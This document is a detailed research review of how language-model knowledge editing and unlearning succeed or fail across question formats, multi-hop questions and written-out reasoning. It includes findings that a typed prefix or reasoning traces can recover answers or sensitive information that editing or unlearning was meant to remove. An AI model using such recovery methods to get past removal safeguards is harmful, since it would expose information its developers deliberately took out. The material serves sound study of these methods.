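Youssef and colleagues reversed over 70% of MEND edits in two models by removing the largest component of each edited matrix. AlphaEdit edits were harder to reverse. The team's method for identifying the new answer succeeded in under 3% of cases, and reversing the edits meant removing 475 components per matrix in GPT-2 XL (about 30% of the total) and 2,162 in LLaMA-3 (about 53%). This still restored 81% and 64% of the original next words, respectively. Removing so many components must remove much of the original matrix along with the edit, so the models could produce these words without everything the edited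 layers had contained. But many of the words may have been generic ones such as "the", which a model can produce without knowing the fact.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained the shared mask on AlphaEdit and found that it restored the original top prediction for 71–78% of unseen edits in three models. They also recovered old answers without changing any weights, by training a prefix of 16 vectors to place in front of every question. They trained the prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, it restored 80% of the original predictions. A prefix of ordinary text, which anyone could type, restored 49%.

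This gives better evidence than the mask does that something of the old fact survives, since the edited model is intact and only its input has changed. However, the prefix works largely by avoiding the edit. It changes the subject's key so that it overlaps less with the key the edit targets, and in MEMIT-edited models the edit's contribution shrank by 64–87%. The old answer could then come from the original weights in the same matrices that MEMIT changed. Baser and colleagues also found that the contribution shrank about as much for facts the prefix failed to recover, so avoiding the edit was not enough by itself. They say that recovery does not show the old knowledge is intact in any particular place.

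The prefix also raised unedited models' average accuracy on factual questions from 36% to 55%, as judged by another language model. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from the prefix making models better at stating facts in general.

None of these experiments tested whether finetuning on many documents can be reversed. Such training can change weights throughout a network, so there may be no single matrix to mask or decompose.

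### Edited models that return to the old answer

Edited models sometimes return to the old answer without any trained mask or prefix. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but the old one in certain contexts. In the paper's example, an edit changes the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but with Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

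They tried three kinds of context: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. For LLaMA-3 8B, the edited models returned to the old answer at these rates:

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Old answer repeated | Question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
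| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

The researchers built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the old answer, so these figures are not estimates of how often edits fail. The table still shows that the problem affects methods besides ROME and MEMIT, and that AlphaEdit, which protects other facts best in several of these tests, is no more resistant to it.

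Xie and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads in the later layers, which the locate-and-edit methods had not changed. When they switched off the heads that most strongly promoted the old answer in ROME-edited LLaMA-3, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, while the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. These heads may be a route that still carries the old fact, or they may just be copying the old answer from the prompt, since all three contexts name or describe it. Putting a third name in the context, such as a past president's, would help distinguish the two. If the model gave that name just as readily, copying would explain the result, and the edit might have erased the old answer. Better evidence for a surviving route would be the model giving the old answer to questions that don't name or describe it, with its weights unchanged since the edit.

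## The capital of France asked in different formats

A database uses the same record to name the capital of France and to check a statement about it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva found that a language model could often give a fact in one question format but not in another. They could also switch off components that a model needed for a fact in one format with little effect on the same fact in other formats. An edit that passes a test in one format might therefore leave the old answer in place in others.

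They used six formats:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? |
| Multiple choice | The same question, with Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia as options |
| Negative multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? (two options) |
| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. |

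The first three formats are generation formats, in which the model has to produce "Paris" itself. In the three choice formats, it only has to pick or judge an answer given in the prompt.

### Whether a fact appears in every format at once

Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 published copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B, saved at different points in its training, on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They recorded when each fact first appeared in each format, and when the model could first handle the format at all, meaning that it reliably gave at least 25% of the facts.

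If all formats draw on one store, then

time the fact appears in a format ≤ the later of (time it first appears in any other format, time the model can handle this format).

Suppose the model first completes "The capital city of France is" correctly at step 80,000 of training and can handle multiple choice from step 99,000. If both formats use a single store of the fact, the model should be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. Failing to do so until step 200,000 would be evidence against a single store.

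A fact counted as present when the probability of the right answer, averaged over ten phrasings and adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6. With four options, this means a raw probability above 0.7, because (0.7 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. The researchers left out cases that could not test the prediction, such as the format in which a fact had first appeared. In 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs of a fact and a format, the fact did not appear in time. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model was 50.3%, or 33.5% under a stricter threshold of 0.8.

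| Format | When the 7B model could handle it | Facts that appeared in time |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | Step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | Step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | After the main stage of pretraining | 65.3% |

These failures could occur even if the model stores each fact in only one place, because a fact may be stored too weakly for the harder formats. Suppose that picking Paris from a list requires a strength of 1 and producing it unaided requires 3. A fact with a strength of 2 would then pass in multiple choice and fail in completion. The 25% rule allows this, since a model can count as handling a format while failing on most facts.

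Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, interpret a similar pattern as a problem of access. They tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Given the passage leading up to a fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer separate questions about 25–33% of them. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list. The study looked only at the models' answers, so it can't show whether the accessible and inaccessible forms of a fact share parameters.

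Difficulty explains part of the OLMo results. Facts that the model already knew in a choice format carried over to formats other than true or false in only 3–42% of cases, depending on the pair of formats, compared with 40–90% for facts it knew in a generation format. But the model sometimes failed to recall a fact in an easier-looking format even when it could complete the statement unaided, which a simple ranking of formats by difficulty would not predict.

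The researchers also tested whether the log-probability of the right answer was the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format, and found that it wasn't. In the final 7B model, the fact alone accounted for 35% of the variance, the format alone for 3%, and particular combinations of fact and format for 23%. This could also result from a single store if a fact's strength affects probability differently in each format, for example because the probability reaches its maximum sooner in multiple choice. The researchers had to look inside the models to separate these explanations.

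### Switching off Paris in one format

For each combination of a fact and a format, Elhelo and colleagues searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that met three conditions. For Paris in open questions, the conditions were:

- **Necessary.** With the set switched off, the probability of "Paris" should fall to the level of guessing, which is zero for an open question and 25% with four options.
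- **Sufficient.** The researchers replaced "France" in the prompt with a placeholder such as "xx", then copied in the set's internal values from the original prompt. The probability of "Paris" should return to its original level.
- **Specific.** Neither operation should affect Paris in other formats, or other countries' capitals in open questions.

The search used a trained mask, like the one that reversed ROME edits, but this mask switched off whole heads and neurons instead of single weights. Training minimised

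loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × size of the set,

where the first three terms measure how far the set is from meeting each condition. If switching off a set left "Paris" with a probability of 0.3 in the open question, for example, the necessity term would be 0.3² = 0.09.

The researchers searched four chat models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Completion didn't suit chat models, so they replaced it with questions that need two facts in sequence. They chose the components using five phrasings of each question and tested those components on two other phrasings.

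A heatmap for official languages in OLMo-2-7B shows the typical result. Switching off the components for a fact in one format lowered accuracy in that format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying the components' values into a prompt without the country's name restored 69–102% of the lost accuracy in the target format. In Gemma-2-27B, the drops ranged from 10% to 93%, with changes of at most 2% elsewhere. In one notable exception in that model, components found for filling in blanks also restored 45% of the lost accuracy in open questions about official languages.

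Elhelo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a shared store with a separate output mechanism for each format. Damage to the store should remove a fact from every format, and damage to an output mechanism should remove every fact from its format, but these ablations removed one fact from one format. By contrast, Cohen and Dehaene's patients, who could compare numbers that they misread aloud, had lost a whole way of using numbers.

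### How much the search could have missed

The main weakness is that the researchers trained the masks to be specific to one format. A search that is penalized for affecting other formats will avoid shared components, even if those contribute most to the answer. Suppose a shared store adds 4 to the score of "Paris" in every format, and another component adds 2 in open questions only. Paris needs a score of 5 to win in an open question but only 3 against the short list in multiple choice. Removing the second component would change only the open answer, so the search would choose it over the shared store, which contributes twice as much.

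| Invented example | Open question (needs 5) | Multiple choice (needs 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 6, correct | 4, correct |
| Open-question component off | 4, wrong | 4, correct |
| Shared store off | 2, wrong | 0, wrong |

The search would select the open-question component, which is necessary and specific, and miss the shared store, which supplies two-thirds of the score. Editing that store could still change the answers in both formats.

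The sufficiency test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because a component that adds only 2 could not restore the answer by itself. But the copied values might work by helping later layers, which the formats share, to find the answer. The same may be true of the two routes for Merkel's mother tongue. Finding format-specific components therefore shows that part of the support for a fact depends on the format, but the formats may still share other parts.

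The researchers initially did not let sets for different formats share any components, which is another possible concern. When they lifted this rule, two sets still shared only about 5% of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. This suggests a small shared core, although the specificity penalty still discouraged sharing.

The study also covers only facts that the models already knew well. A fact was included only if the model reached 75% accuracy on it in every generation format and 85% in every choice format, which left as few as 17 facts for some combinations of model and relation. Less familiar facts might have fewer separate supports, or might exist in only one format.

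### Why choice formats are harder to separate

Components for generation formats were easier to isolate. The researchers measured this with an entanglement score,

score = ⅓ × [(1 − drop in the target) + change in other facts + change in other formats].

If switching off a set lowers accuracy by 80% in the target format, by 4% for other facts and by 6% in other formats, the score is (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. Lower scores mean cleaner separation. The average was 0.11 for generation formats and 0.21 for choice formats.

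This is probably because choosing an answer requires less knowledge than producing one. To pick Paris over Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia, a model could use the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a vaguer link between Paris and France, or the knowledge that the other three cities are in other countries. Stopping the model from choosing Paris may therefore require damaging knowledge that it also uses elsewhere.

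Most of the difference between the two averages comes from the two formats with only two possible answers, true or false (0.25) and negative multiple choice (0.24). Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.15, close to the 0.13 for filling in blanks. The score can also be high just because the target was hard to suppress, even if nothing else changed.

### Recovery through written-out reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can change the format for itself. Asked to choose a landmark's country from a list, it might first write a sentence that names the country and then look for that name among the options. Elhelo and colleagues predicted that reasoning would therefore draw on components for other formats. They switched off the same components as before and compared immediate answers with answers after reasoning. For landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell by these amounts:

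| Components switched off | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the format of the question | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for whichever other format did most damage | At most 8% | 11–31% |

Both results fit the prediction. When the model reasoned before answering, it recovered much of what the first ablation had removed, but it was more vulnerable to damage to the components for other formats. The researchers distinguish format-specific components from interchangeable copies because a model that answers immediately can't easily replace one format's components with another's. A model that reasons first can use the components for other formats as a backup.

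Reasoning can also help in other ways. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, apparently because the extra text gave the model more room to compute. In another test, they gave the model a short list of related facts from its own reasoning, with statements of the answer removed. The list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning even when the model answered immediately.

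Extra computation and related facts could each explain why reasoning recovers an ablated answer, but they explain less well why reasoning suffers when components for other formats are missing. Some of that damage may be unrelated to switching formats, because a missing component has more chances to cause a mistake when the model writes up to 200 tokens before answering.

### Edits that fail after reasoning

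Elhelo and colleagues switched components off but did not edit any facts, so their experiments don't show whether an edit would change the answer in every format. A ROME edit could in principle change the answer in all of them, because ROME attaches the new answer to the subject's name, which appears in each format.

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested edits with and without reasoning in Qwen3-32B. One of their datasets contains realistic changes, such as a company getting a new chief executive, and uses invented people so that the model has no earlier knowledge of them. The edited model gave the new answer to the original question at these rates:

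| Method | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3% | 5.3% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 9.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5% | 17.5% |
| Finetuning on reworded questions | 100% | 96.5% |

One would expect this if the locate-and-edit methods changed what the network uses to answer immediately but not what it uses when it reasons. Sensitivity to wording may explain part of the drop, because ROME's success rate also fell to 37.7% when the researchers rephrased the question and still asked for an immediate answer. But AlphaEdit's success rate was 63.2% on rephrased questions, so wording is unlikely to explain its fall to 17.5%.

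Editing can also harm reasoning in general. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a small weight change can cause large distortions in directions where a model's internal signals are normally weak. But general damage explains little of the drop in Qwen3-32B, since with reasoning the edited models still answered 84–92% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly, compared with 97% before editing.

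The success rates don't show how many of the wrong answers were the old ones. But Gao and colleagues describe a model that returned to its old knowledge after they trained it with their own method, on final answers only. It first recalled the false claim that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, then called the claim "fictional" in its reasoning and reverted. A model may reject a new fact in this way because it conflicts with other knowledge, whether or not a separate copy of the old fact exists.

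Results for other formats are also poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, used seven methods to correct about 2,000 wrong answers in each of three models. They then asked about the corrected facts in reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. The only method that helped much was stating the new fact in the prompt. The others raised the scores slightly or lowered them. Before editing, the models had already answered correctly in some of these formats despite getting the original question wrong, so a model may have no single old answer for an edit to replace.

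### Forgetting that depends on the question

The same problem affects unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model without installing a new answer. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to make models forget facts about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of the correct answer fell by these proportions:

| Method | Open question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
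|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% |
| Training against text about the person | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% |
| Redirecting the person's name to someone else | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% |

The probability of a correct answer can't fall as far in multiple choice, because a model with no knowledge left would still pick the right option some of the time by chance. With four options, for example, Llama-3-8B's initial probability of 71.5% could fall only to 25%, a relative fall of 65%. Even so, a fall of 5.7% after refusal training is very small.

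Refusal training used questions and answers, so the model could learn to refuse a type of question without losing the fact. On open questions, it also lowered the probability of correct answers by 48% for facts the model should have kept. Its results therefore give little evidence of separate stores. The other two methods' results are more informative because neither method trains the model to refuse. Ye and colleagues designed the redirection to work in every format. It makes a rank-one change at the person's name, much as ROME does, so that the model treats Stephen King as Donald Trump, for example. It worked best in all three formats, but in multiple choice the correct answer still kept most of its probability.

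A model's written-out reasoning can reveal knowledge that unlearning has removed from its final answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that after unlearning, the reasoning still revealed sensitive information for 19.7% of test samples.

### Edits that carry over to multiple choice

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence here that formats share something an edit can reach. They edited three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to change which sport the models associate with athletes. In one condition, they finetuned only the MLP layers where a probe found that information about the sport builds up at the athlete's name. In others, they finetuned either the same number of parameters in places chosen by causal tracing or the whole model.

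All the edits used sentence completion, but only edits to the layers that look up the sport carried over well to multiple choice. After those edits, the models chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than after any other kind of edit, and probes found less information about the old sport in them. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models completed the sentence with the new sport, but a probe could still read the old one almost perfectly from the early layers.

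The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. An edit can thus change the answer in one format while leaving old information in the network that can be recovered by asking in another format or by later training.

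These results may be compatible with the finding of format-specific components, because Guo and colleagues retrained whole layers, which could contain both shared components and components for several formats, while the masks selected small sets of components that affected one format at a time. Sports are also easier than capitals, because every athlete in the dataset played one of only three sports. Still, the success on multiple-choice questions shows that an edit trained in one format can change recall in another if it changes the right layers.

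## A new fact used as one step in a longer question

In the tests described so far, the edited fact was the answer, but it can also be one step towards a different answer. An editor might update an older model so that it names Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. The answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should then change too, from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. To find the new answer, the model has to combine the edited fact with the unedited fact that Sunak is married to Murty.

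Answering a multi-hop question requires two or more facts in sequence. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on thousands of these questions in *MQuAKE*. When they used ROME to give GPT-J real-world updates, the model stated the new fact every time they asked for it directly, but it correctly answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions.

### Two benchmarks from 2023

MQuAKE has two datasets. One contains 9,218 chains of two to four facts with invented edits. In one chain, the creator of the film WALL-E changes from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, moves to Beijing. The answer to "In which city is the employer of WALL-E's creator headquartered?" should then change from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing. The other dataset has 1,868 chains, each with one real change between April 2021 and April 2023,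 such as a new head of government.

The researchers kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly. These were the original results for GPT-J, on a 3,000-item subset of the invented edits and on the real changes:

| Method | Invented: new fact recalled | Invented: longer question | Invented: steps written out | Real: new fact recalled | Real: longer question | Real: steps written out |
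|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Finetuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-J was a weak model even in 2023. Before any edit, it correctly answered fewer than half of the longer questions, although it could recall each fact they required. Some of the failures after editing therefore occur because the model is generally poor at combining facts.

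Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits with roughly 19 to 27 test questions each. The six types of test can be illustrated with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Type of test | Example | What should happen |
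|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince becomes an answer |
| Composition after the edited fact | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession becomes an answer |
| Composition before the edited fact | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe becomes an answer, because Prince founded the label |
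| Another name for the subject | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe becomes an answer |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson remains an answer |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. In GPT-2, ROME scored about 38% on each type of composition and 27% on logical generalisation, which *ChainEdit* (2025) calls the most challenging category. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

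Cohen and colleagues also read samples of 200 failed answers. After ROME edits, GPT-2 gave the original answer in 27% of its failures, GPT-NeoX in 24% and LLaMA in 20.5%. In the rest, the models did not answer or gave a different wrong answer. Most failures therefore showed that the model could not use the new fact, but did not show that it had returned to the old one.

All the methods scored at least 86.8% when the question used another name for the subject. "Prince Roger Nelson" still names Prince, whereas "the founder of Paisley Park Records" requires the model to work out who that is, and it may do so too late for the edit to have any effect.

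### Looking up the second fact in later layers

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, describe how a model answers a two-step question without writing out the steps. Applied to "The spouse of the prime minister of the United Kingdom is", their account has three stages:

1. Early layers work out who the prime minister is, at the end of the phrase "the prime minister of the United Kingdom".
2. Middle layers pass that person's identity to the last word of the prompt, together with the information that the question is about a spouse.
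3. Later layers look up the spouse at the last word.

They tested this with activation patching. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, they replaced the internal representation of France at the last word with one of China, expecting the answer to change to "renminbi". Across many such questions, the answer changed as predicted in 85% of cases in Llama-3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the second relation, such as currency with capital, worked in about 55% of cases in both models. The evidence is therefore stronger for the linking person or place than for the relation.

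In unedited models, the linking entity also appeared earlier when the model answered correctly. When Llama-3-8B succeeded, the researchers detected the entity at the last word in 68% of cases, and it first appeared around layer 13 of 32 on average. For facts that the model could state separately but never combined, they detected it in only 18% of cases, at around layer 21. Biran and colleagues had earlier called this problem "hopping too late", because few layers remain for the second lookup.

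An early edit can fail for a related reason. ROME attaches the new answer to a key for a named subject, here the United Kingdom. The question about the prime minister's spouse names the country, so the edited layer can supply "Sunak". The question "Who heads the government of the country where the Beatles formed?" doesn't name it, so the model must first work out that the country is the United Kingdom, and it may do this only after the edited layer. In that case, the edited layer never receives the right key, and later layers can still produce "Boris Johnson".

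If a model can use the same fact as either the first or the second step of a question, both its early and its later layers may be able to retrieve it. An edit to the early layers would then change only the early route, and the route through the later layers would survive.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this by making ROME edits at different depths in GPT-J. They used 240 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact was the first step and 359 in which it was the second, and prompted the model to answer immediately. The last column shows how often neighbouring facts in CounterFact kept their old answers:

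| Layers edited | Edited fact is first step | Edited fact is second step | Average | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5 and 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| 5, 9, 13, 17 and 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

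When only one layer is edited, scores rise with later layers for second-step questions and fall for first-step questions, as the theory predicts. The advantage of late layers for second-step questions is larger than the raw scores show, because late edits also work less well when the prompt is rephrased. The average similarity between a subject's keys in the original and a rephrased prompt fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Dividing each score by the model's accuracy on rephrased questions about the edited fact alone adjusts for this. For second-step questions, the ratio rises from 3.9/79.7, or about 5%, at layer 5 to 10.0/28.1, or about 36%, at layer 20. For first-step questions, it falls from about 31% to 10%.

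Yao and colleagues found a similar contrast between methods in Llama-3-8B. ROME edits to an early layer succeeded on 16.7% of questions when the edited fact was the first step and 7.8% when it was the second. WISE, which adds new weights in a late layer and uses them when a prompt resembles an edit, succeeded on 49.9% and 67.4%, respectively.

### When writing out the steps does not help

Late lookup does not seem to be the only problem. Writing out the steps should largely solve it, because once the model has written "The Beatles formed in the United Kingdom", the country's name is in the text and early layers can process it. This did help in the original MQuAKE tests, but ROME still reached only 11.3% on the real changes. The same edited models could recall every fact in the chain for 97.7% of the items when asked about each separately.

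Another cause is that the new fact can be too strong. When asked for the prime minister's spouse, an edited model may give the intermediate answer, "Rishi Sunak". He et al. measured this by removing the intermediate answer from the model's output and counting how often the correct final answer then ranked first. In the unedited GPT-J, the intermediate answer blocked 3.2% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. This rose to 29.8% after an edit to layer 5 and 55.8% after edits to six layers.

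They also found that the original answer stayed among the edited model's ten most likely words in 46% of cases, and suggested that ROME overwhelms old knowledge without erasing it. The finding is weak evidence for this, because the edit may raise the scores of similar answers, as with radium and krypton. The blocking does show that an edit can fail on a longer question even when its new content reaches the end of the network.

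Recall may also be a poor guide to whether a model can use a fact. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert facts, which the model can only recall. The ease with which a fact could be read from the model's internal values before finetuning predicted later generalisation better than recall did. The paper concerns statistical inferences rather than two-step questions, but it gives another reason not to treat a correct direct answer as proof that the model can use an edited fact.

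### Shortcuts to the old final answer

A model may also answer a longer question without working through its steps. News articles often called Carrie Johnson the prime minister's wife, so a model could learn to link "the British prime minister's wife" directly to her name. An edit that replaced Boris Johnson with Sunak as prime minister, even in every layer, would leave that link in place, and the model could still answer "Carrie Johnson".

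Yao and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. Because the tower and Paris often appear together, a model can take a shortcut and answer correctly without identifying France. Researchers can test for shortcuts by leaving out the first relation and checking whether the model still gives the final answer. This test isn't conclusive, because the model sometimes supplies the missing step itself. Yao and colleagues removed shortcut cases from their analysis of two-step reasoning, so their evidence for late lookup doesn't depend on those cases.

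Shortcuts make the fall in MQuAKE scores harder to interpret. Some of the unedited GPT-J's 40.5% score may have come from pairings it had seen in training, such as the prime minister and Carrie Johnson. The training data has no such pairings for the invented chains tested after an edit, such as the one that puts the employer of WALL-E's creator in Beijing. An edited model therefore has to combine facts where the original model may not have needed to.

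A shortcut is also a separate fact from the one the editor changed, so a model that still names Carrie Johnson may have no remaining route from the United Kingdom to Boris Johnson. Similarly, in the reverse question about England's capital, "London" came from a fact that the edit had not targeted. A question with no familiar pairing could help distinguish a shortcut from a surviving route. For example, the question could give the prime minister an arbitrary seat number and ask for that number.

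### Training the model to use the new fact

CaKE, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, trains on questions of this artificial kind. Suppose a person has changed citizenship from Switzerland to Japan. The training data includes plain statements of the new fact and two kinds of exercise:

- **Using the fact late.** Three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and the person in green is the one whose citizenship changed. The model has to name the citizenship of the person in green, so it must identify the person before it can look up the new fact.
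- **Using the fact as a first step.** A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72. The model has to say which page mentions the person's country of citizenship, so it must recall Japan before it can find the page.

The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the model can't have learned a shortcut to the answer in advance. Another language model writes the exercises from templates, and the whole dataset costs about 20 dollars. The editor then finetunes all layers of the model with LoRA, which learns small additions to the weight matrices.

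Yao and colleagues tested CaKE on both the original MQuAKE subset of invented edits and a corrected version. In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues had fixed conflicts between facts in the original subset. Such conflicts matter when a researcher makes many edits at once. If one item moves a university to Beijing and another item's answer depends on its old location, no model can get both right. The correction changed most scores only slightly, with ROME going from 17.6% to 15.5% and CaKE from 57.3% to 57.1%. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

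| Method | Each step asked separately, corrected set | Longer questions, corrected set | Longer questions, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.4% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| MEMIT | 74.0% | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.7% | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| WISE | 37.2% | 21.0% | 62.9% |
| IFMET | 75.3% | 36.5% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA finetuning | 64.7% | 24.6% | 66.0% |
| CaKE | 90.1% | 57.1% | 81.4% |

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced IFMET, which edits both early and late layers. It did better than methods that edit only early layers, although Yao and colleagues tested their own version because the original code was unavailable.

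The scores for real changes need some caution because Llama-3 may have learned many of the "new" facts before the edit. Zhong and colleagues excluded an older model, from 2023, from tests on this dataset because its training data probably already contained the changes. The invented edits avoid this problem, and CaKE still did much better than the other methods on them.

Larger models also seem better at using a new fact in further reasoning, even when the training data only states the fact. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, ordinary LoRA finetuning on the new facts reached 50.2% on the corrected set and CaKE reached 63.3%. CaKE's exercises therefore added about 13 points, compared with 32 in the smaller model.

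### Editing the circuit or several layers

CaKE changes all layers and lets training determine where the new fact goes. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, instead look for the connections that the model uses for a longer question and train only the parts they belong to. Their method, MCircKE, compares a prompt about one person, such as the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, with the same prompt about Lionel Messi. It estimates the importance of each connection between model components as

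importance ≈ (value on the first prompt − value on the second) × average effect of a small change in that value,

where the effect is on the model's loss and the average covers several points between the two prompts. The method keeps the few thousand connections with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and applies LoRA only to the attention and MLP components they join.

The circuits are also some evidence of two stages. In GPT-2 Large, attention heads that mainly affected the intermediate answer tended to be in earlier layers than heads that mainly affected the final answer, although many heads affected both. For a two-step question about the game Crysis 2, the circuit included middle and late components that were inactive when the researchers asked for the second fact alone. If the shorter question were used to choose where to edit, the edit could miss those components.

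| Accuracy on longer questions | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.0% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| CaKE | 35.0% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| MCircKE | 50.4% | 49.0% | 59.3% |

MCircKE scored highest in all three models, but its lead over CaKE shrank from about 15 points in the smallest to 3 in the largest. It trains only on the single new fact, but it finds the circuit using a longer prompt built from the original chain of facts. An ordinary editor would lack this advantage, because someone who updates a model's answer to who is prime minister doesn't usually know whether users will ask about that person's spouse, birthplace or political party.

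After editing with MCircKE, GPT-2 Large correctly answered 67.9% of two-step questions but only 64.9% of direct questions. If the model had to retrieve the new fact to answer the two-step questions, one would expect the reverse. Lenient scoring across several wordings might explain this, or the edit may have changed some final answers without making the new fact reliably available.

He and colleagues tried a simpler repair, which they call redundant editing. They compute a separate ROME edit for each of several layers and insert them all, so that a copy is available whether the model uses the fact early or late. With six layers, average accuracy on two-step questions rose 15.5 points, from 16.1% to 31.6%. Combinations of two to five layers gained only 0.9 to 7.8 points.

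The gain came entirely from questions in which the edited fact was the second step, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. Accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3% when the edited fact was the first step. The share of neighbouring facts preserved also fell, from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive.

The copies may have helped through their combined strength as well as their positions. Editing layers 5 and 20 together should help with both kinds of question, yet it scored just 6.4% on second-step questions, less than editing layer 20 alone. He and colleagues attribute this to late edits generalising poorly, which makes copies in the middle layers useful. But each of the six edits was strong enough to work by itself, so together they also pushed the network much harder towards the new answer. Comparing six ordinary copies with six weakened ones would help separate the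 effects of position and strength.

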